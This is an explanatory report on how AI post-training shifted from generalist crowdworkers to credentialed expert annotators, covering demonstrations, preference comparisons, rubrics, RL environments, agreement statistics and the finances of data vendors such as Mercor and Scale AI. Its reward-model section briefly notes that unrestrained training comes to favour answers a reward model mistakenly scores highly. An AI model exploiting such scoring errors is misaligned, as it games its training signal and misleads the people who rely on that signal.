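# The shift from generalist crowdworkers to credentialed expert annotators in AI training data

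## What human annotators contribute to post-training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in two stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. Post-training then shapes how the model answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers need this second stage because predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues noted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

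Human annotators supply much of the material for post-training by writing example answers, comparing or grading models' answers, and building practice tasks. In the early years, most were generalist crowdworkers, whom developers hired without requiring specialist qualifications. From about 2023, developers turned increasingly to credentialed experts, whom they hire for a degree, licence or professional record in the relevant field. Physicians cost more per hour than crowdworkers, and what developers get for the money depends on the format of the work.

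### One medical question in four formats

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question that shows the differences well. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. In the question, a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. His blood pH is 7.05 and his base deficit, a measure of the excess, is 40 milliequivalents per litre. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours?

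The usual formula multiplies the base deficit by the body weight and by 0.3, so 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). But the reference answer in the dataset is about 150 mEq over the first four hours, because correcting the acidosis too fast can harm the patient. Someone who can follow the arithmetic but knows no medicine could easily mistake 780 for the right answer.

**Demonstration.** The annotator writes the answer the model ought to give: the formula, the full deficit of 780 mEq, the reason for correcting only part of it, and the recommendation of 150 mEq. The developer then trains the model to imitate this answer, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotator's words more probable in response to similar questions. If the annotator forgets to mention partial correction, the model learns from an answer without it.

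**Preference comparison.** The annotator compares two model answers. Suppose both calculate 780 mEq, but answer A recommends giving all of it and answer B recommends giving 150 mEq. The annotator marks B as better. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to choose one of six grades, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and to justify the choice in one or two sentences.

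The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. Training fits the scores so that the probability that a person prefers B to A is σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for B gives about 88%. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model, because unrestricted training starts to favor answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

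A **rubric** is a list of separately checkable criteria for a good answer to one question. Gunjal and colleagues give a rubric with seven criteria for the bicarbonate case. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote it from the reference answer, but a physician paid to annotate would produce the same kind of list. An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, checks each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the weight of all the criteria. The table applies the weights from Gunjal and colleagues' training runs to the two answers above.

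| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Answer A (780 mEq) | Answer B (150 mEq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | doubtful | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | met |
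| Reads the base deficit as a reason for caution | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Mentions the danger of overcorrection | 0.9 | not met | met |

Answer B earns 5.3/5.3 = 1. Answer A shows the calculation but never adjusts the dose, so it earns 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 from a strict judge and 2.4/5.3 = 0.45 from a lenient one. This kind of leniency is a known fault. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when an LLM judge gives a high score on a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information.

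**Task in an RL environment.** An RL environment is a simulated workplace in which a model learns by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task adds an instruction and a grader. Their examples, none of them medical, are code repositories and copies of websites, financial terminals and spreadsheet programs. A clinical version of the bicarbonate question might give the model a mock hospital record, where it has to find the patient's weight and blood results and then enter an order. Humans would contribute the patient file, the instruction and a small program that accepts any order within a dose range set by a physician.

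This kind of check gives a verifiable reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, without anyone reading the answer. The model attempts the task many times, and training reinforces what the successful attempts did. If all the attempts pass or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time. A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, which one founder guarded against by having a second annotator solve it blind.

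Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is mathematically a rubric with a single criterion. This is a weakness in medicine, because a grader that checks only the dose cannot tell whether an answer of 150 came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe that answers to many open-ended medical questions may be partly correct, incomplete or wrong in clinically important ways, and that no cheap automatic check exists for them. Rubrics from physicians make it possible to grade such answers, but the cost makes it hard to involve a physician in every question.

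Developers often combine the formats. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, describes a short phase of imitation to stabilise the answers' structure, followed by reinforcement learning on rubric scores. A bad criterion or faulty grader affects more of the training than a bad demonstration, which is one example among thousands, because it rewards the same error in every attempt the model makes at the task.

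### The generalist workforce of the early period

The best-documented early annotators worked on InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI to write demonstrations and rank outputs. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. To be hired, applicants had to agree closely with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, and write careful replies to delicate prompts. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Applicants also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The test did not cover medicine, law or any other profession.

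Of the 19 OpenAI contractors who answered a survey, nearly nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree, and none had a doctorate. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each. OpenAI did not match annotators to prompts by field, and the prompts of the time seldom required it. About 46% were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11% were for brainstorming. The method worked well for this purpose. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

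Two years later, NVIDIA hired on a bigger scale for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), using about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotators could not program, so the team filtered out prompts containing code and told annotators to skip any that remained. The list of tasks to skip did not include medicine or law. Annotators who could not verify the key facts in an answer could tick "not confident" and still rate it.

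The successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, included code again, and more than 6,400 people took part. Wang and colleagues changed the hiring rules to require a relevant degree for the science and mathematics questions and work experience in software engineering for the code.

### What agreement between annotators measures

Developers rarely have an answer key for this work, so they commonly judge its quality by inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often annotators give the same label to the same item. A plain percentage flatters the annotators. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, explains that two people who both favour one label will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

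κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 medical answers is safe.

| | Annotator 2: safe | Annotator 2: unsafe |
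|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: safe** | 60 | 10 |
| **Annotator 1: unsafe** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, so P_o = 0.80. Each says "safe" 70% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52, well below the raw agreement of 0.80.

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most answers, if one label dominates. If the four cells of a two-by-two table hold 90, 5, 5 and 0, the annotators agree on 90% of the answers, but expected agreement is 90.5%, so kappa falls just below zero. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* gives a formula for such tables with the numerator 2(ad − bc), where a and d count the agreements on each label and b and c count the disagreements. If the annotators never agree on the rare label, d is zero and kappa cannot be positive. In *The development and evaluation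 of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was 0.027. The same could happen when annotators label answers as safe or unsafe, because the unsafe answers, which are the ones that matter, may also be rare.

For ratings on a scale, researchers measure agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones. With the quadratic weights used in HelpSteer2, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. Agreement about helpfulness rose from 0.465 at the start of the project to 0.706 partway through and 0.791 at the end.

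Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines with Scale AI during the project. Scale AI put every annotation through at least two human reviews and removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. Three people rated each answer, and two more joined when the first three were far apart. The team kept only the three ratings closest to one another, then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which large disagreements remained. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

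Clearer guidelines may well have improved the labels, but discarding dissenting answers raises kappa whether or not the labels improve. In the table above, deleting half of the disputed answers, five from each cell of disagreement, raises kappa from 0.52 to 0.72 even though neither annotator has changed a judgment. HelpSteer2 used both methods, so its figures cannot show how much of the gain came from better work.

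Even honest agreement between annotators shows only that they are consistent. James separates reliability, whether annotators apply a scheme in the same way, from validity, whether they measure the right thing. Two generalists who both choose the 780 mEq answer because its arithmetic checks out and its tone is confident agree perfectly, but both are wrong. Physicians, meanwhile, may disagree about a borderline dose because the evidence is unclear. Experts who trained in the same tradition may also share a bias, which their high agreement will hide.

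In the NVIDIA data, kappa, which measures agreement between annotators, reveals little about expertise. After outlying ratings were removed from HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was 0.896 for general questions and 0.894 for science and mathematics, where annotators needed a degree. The two groups rated different questions, and kappa doesn't show which group was right more often. For InstructGPT, the contractors who passed the screening test agreed with one another less often (72.6% of the time) than a separate group who never took it (77.3%).

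### Three meanings of "expert"

A developer worried about shared mistakes may decide to hire experts, but "expert" can mean three things. The person may have a credential, such as a medical licence, a degree or years in a job. They may have shown skill on a test, for instance by scoring well in an examination on acid–base disorders. Or they may have a record of accuracy on the task itself, such as how often they picked the answer that turned out to be correct in the last hundred pairs of dosing answers they compared.

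Machine-learning researchers rely heavily on credentials to define expertise. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that invoke expertise and found no explicit definition in 51. Where they could identify a basis, it was mostly education, profession or work experience, and their categories do not include measured accuracy. Definitions can also be loose. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) counts as an expert anyone who annotates because of domain knowledge or prior experience with the task, which would include both a cardiologist new to annotation and a crowdworker who has done the task many times.

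Some projects ask candidates for more than one kind of evidence. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, candidates needed at least three years of practical experience, then had to take an examination in their field and complete a trial annotation, which a senior annotator reviewed. The trial comes close to measuring accuracy on the task, but the standard is another expert's opinion. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT had the same limit because it used the researchers' own labels as the standard, and it did not involve credentials.

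The distinction matters because a person can have one of the three without the others. *Expert Status and Performance*, a study of scientific experts, found that qualifications and experience were associated with high standing among peers but were often poor guides to accuracy, and that only testing could identify the accurate people. But testing requires questions that someone can already answer reliably. A hospital could assemble a set of such questions about bicarbonate doses. At the edge of a field, nobody has reliable answers to test against, so a developer hiring experts for that work must rely on credentials, test scores from easier questions, and whether the experts agree.

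## How hiring moved from crowdworkers to specialists, 2023 to 2026

Most AI developers buy human training data from vendors, which recruit and pay the annotators. In the early 2020s Scale AI owned the largest labelling platform, according to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors. Scale had grown by providing small, simple tasks. Its website Remotasks paid freelancers, most of them outside the United States, to label pictures for self-driving cars and other vision systems.

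### Scale AI and its first rivals, 2023 to 2024

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought demand for a different kind of work, rating chatbot answers. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model method described above, and other developers now wanted such ratings too. In its September 2023 statement *Scale and Remotasks*, Scale AI called RLHF critical to making AI safe and accurate, and wrote that its employees and contractors around the world supported it.

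Scale also began to ask for doctorates. In an undated advertisement, *PhD Data Partner, Contract*, Scale AI sought people with a completed PhD in computer science, mathematics, or a natural or social science to write and answer prompts in their own field. Without a date, we can't tell from the advertisement when the change began, but it was well under way by 2024. Fast Company Middle East described a newer and larger Scale platform, Outlier, which regularly advertised hundreds of roles in subjects that included coding, nuclear physics, philosophy, law and music. Outlier's general manager said it had paid tens of thousands of freelancers hundreds of millions of dollars over the past year. Remotasks, the smaller platform, still dealt mainly with images. Outlier wasn't only for the highly qualified, though. Many of its roles required a language, such as Norwegian or Farsi, and others were for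 "self help".

Scale's main competitor in rating chatbots was Surge AI, which the data scientist Edwin Chen started in 2020 with his own money. *Feeding the machine*, a Verge feature, describes how Surge grew with little publicity while Scale supplied much of the human feedback. Contrary Research puts Surge's network at about a million annotators and its 2024 revenue at more than $1.2 billion, compared with about $870 million for Scale.

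Several other vendors started out in recruitment. Mercor began in January 2023, when three 19-year-old students, Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, matched software developers in India with American start-ups through WhatsApp and Google Sheets. Their first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept about 30%. By the middle of the year they had built an AI interviewer to screen applicants. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. According to The Verge's *Who's making the most money in AI?*, the engineers complained of missing pay and chaotic management on Scale's platform, and Foody decided to sell directly to the AI developers.

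Turing, which had matched companies with programmers since 2018, also moved into training data when OpenAI hired it to help train models that write code. Handshake, a job site for American students and graduates, entered the business in 2025 with 18 million people already on its platform. Mercor, Turing and Handshake all had long lists of qualified people before they sold any training data, which gave them an advantage once developers cared more about annotators' qualifications than their number.

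### Meta's stake in Scale AI and xAI's dismissals, 2025

In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. Scale's other customers now had to worry that their orders for training data might show a competitor which skills they were training their models to have. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also left. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, concludes from the episode that neutrality had become part of what a vendor sells.

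Rivals took over much of the business. Hiremath said it is rare in the start-up world that "your biggest competitor gets torpedoed overnight". Contrary Research partly credits the departures for the rise in Mercor's annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) from about $75 million in February 2025 to $450 million in October. That is growth of about 25% a month, but Mercor had been growing faster before. TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025) summarises an interview in which Foody gave an average of 45% a month for the year up to June. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets larger, so Scale's troubles may still have helped Mercor a good deal. Those troubles determined which vendor got the orders but had little to do with why developers wanted specialists.

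xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the most explicit switch from generalists to specialists. It employs many of its annotators directly and calls them tutors. On September 12, 2025, it emailed its annotation team, the largest in the company, to announce cuts among the general tutors. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* cites a Business Insider report that at least 500 people lost their jobs. They would be paid until their contracts ended or until November 30. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes the email, in which xAI told them it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". The next day, xAI announced that it would immediately increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, hiring in science, finance, medicine, safety and other fields, but it did not give the team's current size.

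Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors the following month, Business Insider reported. But xAI's demand for specialists did not rise steadily. In early 2026 the company was recruiting accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians, and by June it had paused this hiring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). It kept its existing specialists. A few days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the team still had hundreds of experts and that an engineer from the satellite-internet service Starlink would take charge of it.

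### The vendors' finances in 2026

The best financial evidence comes from Mercor documents that journalists obtained. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (The Information, July 2026) reports that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor has told potential investors that its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

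Gross revenue is everything a vendor bills, including the money it passes on to annotators. Mercor's annotators earned an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Contrary Research. If Mercor adds a 35% markup to that rate, the customer pays $114.75 and Mercor keeps $29.75. Its gross margin, the share of the bill left after paying the annotator, is 26%. If Mercor instead keeps 35% of the bill, the customer pays about $131 and Mercor keeps about $46. Contrary Research uses the 35% figure in both senses, so the range for what Mercor earned is wide.

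Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Contractors received roughly two-thirds of revenue. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, gives a similar share of 60–70%. If the margin for the first half of 2026 was between 27% and 33%, Mercor kept between $166 million and $203 million of its $614 million in revenue, before salaries, computing and other costs. Its profit in the first half of 2025 was only $6 million.

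Annualized figures make vendors look even larger. Foody announced in July that Mercor's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June, or about $167 million in billings that month. Its monthly average for the first six months was $102 million. Both numbers can be right for a company growing this fast, but annualizing June's revenue means assuming that customers will keep ordering at that rate for a year.

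The same caution applies to Handshake. Two people cited in The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* said its gross annualized revenue from AI training reached nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January and no more than $10 million a year earlier. At a margin like Mercor's, Handshake would keep about a third of that revenue. The table lists the main vendors and includes a valuation of Surge from Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The revenue figures cover different periods and use different definitions, so they can't be used to rank the vendors.

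| Vendor | Original business | Revenue | Valuation | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Data labelling (2016) | About $870 million in 2024 | About $29 billion, implied by Meta's purchase in June 2025 | Contrary Research |
| Surge AI | Human feedback (2020) | Over $1.2 billion in 2024 | $25 billion in 2025 | Contrary Research; Advisor Perspectives |
| Turing | Matching programmers with companies (2018) | About $300 million, annualized | $2.2 billion in March 2025 | Contrary Research |
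| Handshake | Student job site (2014) | Nearly $1 billion, gross and annualized, in 2026 | $3.5 billion in 2022, before it sold training data | The Information; Contrary Research |
| Mercor | Matching programmers with companies (2023) | $614 million gross in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion in November 2026 | The Information; Riley |

Mercor's dependence on a few customers became a problem in March 2026, when it suffered a supply-chain attack, in which intruders reach a company through software or services it relies on. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor, and Meta had not resumed it by late July. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, describes Meta as a customer lost to the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed, and Mercor's annualized revenue still doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion within four months. But Mercor gets 91% of its revenue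 from model developers, so it could not absorb the loss of many more customers as large as Meta.

Mercor has told investors that it expects model developers' share of its revenue to fall below a third by 2030 and its gross margin to reach 56%, with banks and other large companies buying tests and training for their own models. It made these forecasts while raising money. In November 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced $750 million of investment at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025. Part of the money went to buying shares from employees, and *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) notes that Mercor has not disclosed how much was left as new capital. Later that month, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that the company would open an office in Asia in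 2027 and look for customers among Chinese AI developers.

The size of the workforce is harder to establish than the revenue. Foody writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week, less than 1% of that number. Contrary Research reports the same 30,000 for October 2025, with payments of more than $1.5 million a day. Spread evenly, this is about $350 a week for each contractor, or roughly four hours' work at the average rate. The daily payment figure may be too high for an ordinary day, or calculated on a different basis from revenue, because over a full year it would come to about $550 million, more than the $450 million of annualized revenue that Mercor reported that month.

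### How a vendor turns an applicant into training data

*You Could Be Next*, a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, follows one recruit through the whole process. 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site, published a translation titled *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. The recruit, who goes by the pseudonym Katya, had been a freelance journalist and then worked in content marketing until AI automated much of that job. Contrary Research describes the same steps from the company's side.

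A vendor first has to find people. Katya saw a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, from a firm called Crossing Hurdles. The link led to Mercor, which asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI called Melvin. She thought it was a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply and did.

Mercor's AI interview lasts about 20 minutes. A synthetic voice asks about the applicant's résumé and follows up on the answers, while software assesses technical depth, reasoning, communication and knowledge of the field. Applicants may take it up to three times. For some roles, Mercor also gives a written test beforehand, in which applicants use a rubric to judge model answers. A pass counts for other suitable projects, so a physician who passes an assessment of diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to retake it. Later projects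 therefore depend on how well the original assessment measured the skill.

Successful applicants then go through identity and background checks, fill in a tax form and set up payment. They sign a work agreement and a second agreement in which they promise confidentiality and give up their rights to what they write. Katya also had to install monitoring software on her computer before she could begin.

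Katya's project already had several hundred people on it, who communicated over Slack. Each annotator wrote a question that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer, and then listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took several hours and produced a prompt, a demonstration and a rubric, which a developer can use for imitation and for reinforcement learning. The managers never told Katya whose model she was helping to train and referred only to "the client".

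Other workers then reviewed what she had written. The vendor sends the developer the items that pass review. Some vendors manage the whole process. Invisible Technologies, for instance, divides a project into tasks, finds and trains the annotators, checks the quality and delivers a finished dataset. Others leave more to the developer, and on some Mercor projects contractors log in to the developer's own tools.

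Vendors also learn about workers from the projects they complete. Contrary Research expects Mercor to match people with future projects based on records of their past ones, including which annotators produce the labels with the highest agreement. Such records could become evidence of accuracy on the task itself, though agreement alone would not show it.

### From comparisons to rubrics and simulated workplaces

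Vendors first marketed specialists as better raters. For a question about a diagnosis, Mercor might hire board-certified physicians to rank several answers by clinical reasoning and by how well each would inform the patient. The method was the same as for InstructGPT, but the raters were now specialists.

Rubrics changed what annotators produced. Unlike a ranking, which covers only the answers being compared, a rubric can grade any later answer to the same question, including answers from models that did not exist when the expert wrote it, as long as an LLM judge can apply the criteria. Mercor's first benchmark, the AI Productivity Index (APEX) of October 2025, shows the labour involved. About 100 experts prepared 200 cases in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, each of which would take a professional one to eight hours. The rubrics had 29 criteria on average, or about 5,800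 in all.

Rubrics have also become more elaborate. In December 2025 Mercor released a benchmark of consumer tasks, such as shopping and home repair, in which an answer must meet a "hurdle" criterion, the main thing the user wanted, before it can earn points for anything else. The benchmark also deducts points for broken links and for claims that the cited web pages do not support. On the bicarbonate question, the answer that recommended the full 780 mEq earned 0.32 from a strict judge for its correct arithmetic and use of the patient's data. It would have earned nothing if recommending the correct dose had been a hurdle.

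In 2026 vendors moved further towards RL environments. For APEX-Agents, released in January, Mercor surveyed hundreds of people in professional services and built simulated projects in banking, consulting and law, with files, tools and traces of colleagues' work. Experts then wrote the tasks and defined what client-ready work would look like. Models at the time completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks on the first attempt, and the best reached 40% with eight attempts. Mercor had an interest in this result, because low scores on its benchmarks suggest a need for the data it sells.

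Mercor has also bought companies to build environments faster. It acquired Sepal AI in February 2026 and, in July, Deeptune, in which Foody was already an investor. Deeptune's staff had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Demand seemed assured because Anthropic's leaders had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in 2026. The specialist is one of several contributors to this kind of project. Engineers build the copy of a spreadsheet program or document store, and a banker, for example, supplies a realistic assignment and the standard for judging the result.

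Mercor still sells the older formats. Contrary Research lists preference rankings among the company's core services, along with demonstrations such as legal analyses and financial models.

### Why developers wanted specialists

Hiring shifted to specialists partly because errors became harder to spot as chatbots improved. A reward model learns whatever the raters prefer, including their mistakes. A careful crowdworker could mark down a chatbot that contradicted itself or ignored the question, but once its answers were fluent and mostly correct, the remaining errors were in the substance. *Feeding the machine* gives the example of medical advice, which only someone with medical training can judge. According to *You Could Be Next*, developers grew worried around 2025 that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for serious work. This describes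 what people in the industry believed and does not measure how many errors the raters had missed.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks created a separate need for specialists. Models improved quickly at programming because a computer can test whether code compiles and prints the right output, which lets them learn from a great many attempts. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so developers paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write standards detailed enough for a machine to recognise good work. Writing these standards can require a specialist even when crowdworkers could pick the better of two answers perfectly well.

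The tasks also had to keep getting harder. A model learns nothing from a task it always solves, so each improvement in the model makes some existing tasks useless for training it. In June 2025 Foody said that reinforcement learning worked so well that models soon mastered any existing evaluation, so developers needed new evaluations and environments, both of which he sells, in new fields. A person usually has to know a field well to write a problem just beyond a strong model's ability and to know the answer.

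Foody argued in the same interview that training now called for working professionals more than for academics. Zeff (2025), in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, explains one reason for hiring them. Banks, consultancies and law firms are reluctant to sell their internal data to companies that hope to automate their work, so developers pay former senior employees for what they know about how the work is done. This knowledge comes from experience of a particular workplace, and a university examination would reveal little of it.

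Meanwhile, language models took over some of the work that generalists used to do. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o write their rubrics. A developer that once needed a person for every comparison can now pay one physician for an afternoon, then use a rubric and an LLM judge to grade thousands of answers automatically. It is unclear how many generalist jobs disappeared because of this. In its email, xAI cited a change of focus and did not mention automation. Contrary Research names training data written by models, and rewards that need no human judgment, as the main long-term danger to Mercor's business. Both would replace experts as well as generalists.

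The supply of specialists also mattered. The title of beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, which presents extracts from *You Could Be Next*, names some of the groups who took up the work. Well-qualified people without secure jobs could start within days, on contracts that covered only the current project. Without them, developers would still have wanted specialists for the same reasons, but hiring would have been slower and more expensive.

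### The generalist work that remains

Generalist projects continue, including at some of the vendors best known for experts. Contrary Research notes that Mercor uses annotators without special credentials to write demonstrations of summarising, following instructions and ordinary conversation. Katya's second job at Mercor was also generalist work. She rated a chatbot's conversations with real users, judging whether it had followed instructions and struck the right tone. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English.

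Developers also hire for such work directly. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Darius Osborne, who had worked for his university newspaper and in newsrooms during the summers but could not find a junior journalism job after graduating. He became a data-labelling analyst for Meta, where he checks AI-generated videos and prompts against quality standards. Osborne has a degree, as did most of the InstructGPT contractors, but his job is generalist work. The graduates that vendors count among their annotators may therefore not be experts working in their own fields.

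Reliable figures for generalist pay are scarce. In September 2025 Foody put Mercor's average rate at $95 an hour and that of Scale and Surge at about $30. The figure for Scale and Surge comes from a competitor, and Contrary Research gives Mercor's average in October 2025 as $85. Specialist offers have remained much higher than generalist pay. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported in November 2026 that platforms were recruiting professionals for $100 an hour or more.

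Neither group can count on the work lasting. Two days after Katya began her first project, it stopped without warning. A few days later, a supervisor told everyone on the Slack channel that it was cancelled. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor next offered her a project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call set for 45 minutes after she was to sign the contract. She accepted, and because she feared that this project would be cancelled too, she worked until she had to sleep.

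Wilkins reported in *Short Changed* in late 2025 that companies such as Mercor were ending thousands of contracts and then restarting the work at much lower rates. One contractor told Business Insider that a project had closed and been replaced by a similar one paying $10 an hour less. Workers accepted such terms because they needed the income, "even if it's demoralizing", as one told Wilkins.

The vendor Mercor hires its annotators as independent contractors, so it can stop paying them as soon as a customer stops a project. Nearly all its revenue comes from a few developers, and a change of plan at one of them can leave hundreds of people without work in a day. In October 2025, annotators and other hourly workers challenged the arrangement in a California class action against Mercor and OpenAI. They argue that the companies should have treated them as employees, and claim unpaid overtime,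 missed meal breaks and unreimbursed expenses. They also object to the monitoring software on their own computers. Contrary Research warns that if Mercor had to reclassify its contractors as employees, the cost of benefits, overtime and payroll taxes could use up its entire margin.

Sama, an older annotation company that had worked for Meta and OpenAI, told its creditors in November 2026 that it was closing and selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Sama blamed lawsuits, so its closure is poor evidence that specialists had taken its business.

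## Four views of what the shift shows

A developer that pays a physician $100 an hour must expect a benefit, but the rate alone doesn't show what the physician adds to the model. Mercor and several other vendors hold that expert judgment is now the scarce input to AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers could cut most of their spending on expert labels and lose less than a quarter of their speed. Edwin Chen of Surge AI attributes good data to how a vendor selects and reviews its annotators, regardless of their degrees. Researchers on scalable oversight, who study how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't reliably judge unaided, expect models to surpass the experts too.

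### Expert judgment as the scarce input

Brendan Foody of Mercor set out the vendors' case in a 2026 talk, Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so the scores have to be right. Foody argued that in most fields a model can't reliably score its own work, just as students can't grade their own homework, so the standard has to come from someone better at the work than the model. If he is right, every further gain in law, banking or medicine requires time from the limited number of people who are still better than the model in those fields.

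On the bicarbonate question, a model that recommends the full 780 mEq would also write that dose into its rubric, and training would then reinforce the harmful answer. Foody guessed that Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, might get half the criteria right if it wrote a rubric for its own mistakes. He considers that too noisy for training.

He also named exceptions. In mathematics, a model can learn from whether its answer was correct. In cybersecurity, one AI agent can attack a system while another defends it. A weak model can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes. The argument therefore applies to the most capable models in fields where no program can check the work. Mercor's business is in those fields, and its network supplied 2.5 million hours of experts' time in the second quarter of 2026.

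Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that sells RL environments for software engineering, argued in *Sweatshop data is over* that getting experts' unwritten knowledge into AI systems had become the bottleneck. Cheap labelling, they wrote, had already taught models the basics, and long, complicated work remained. An infrastructure engineer, for example, has to build systems that survive failures, resist attack and cope with growth. Code can pass a few simple tests and meet none of these standards, but experienced engineers know what to look for.

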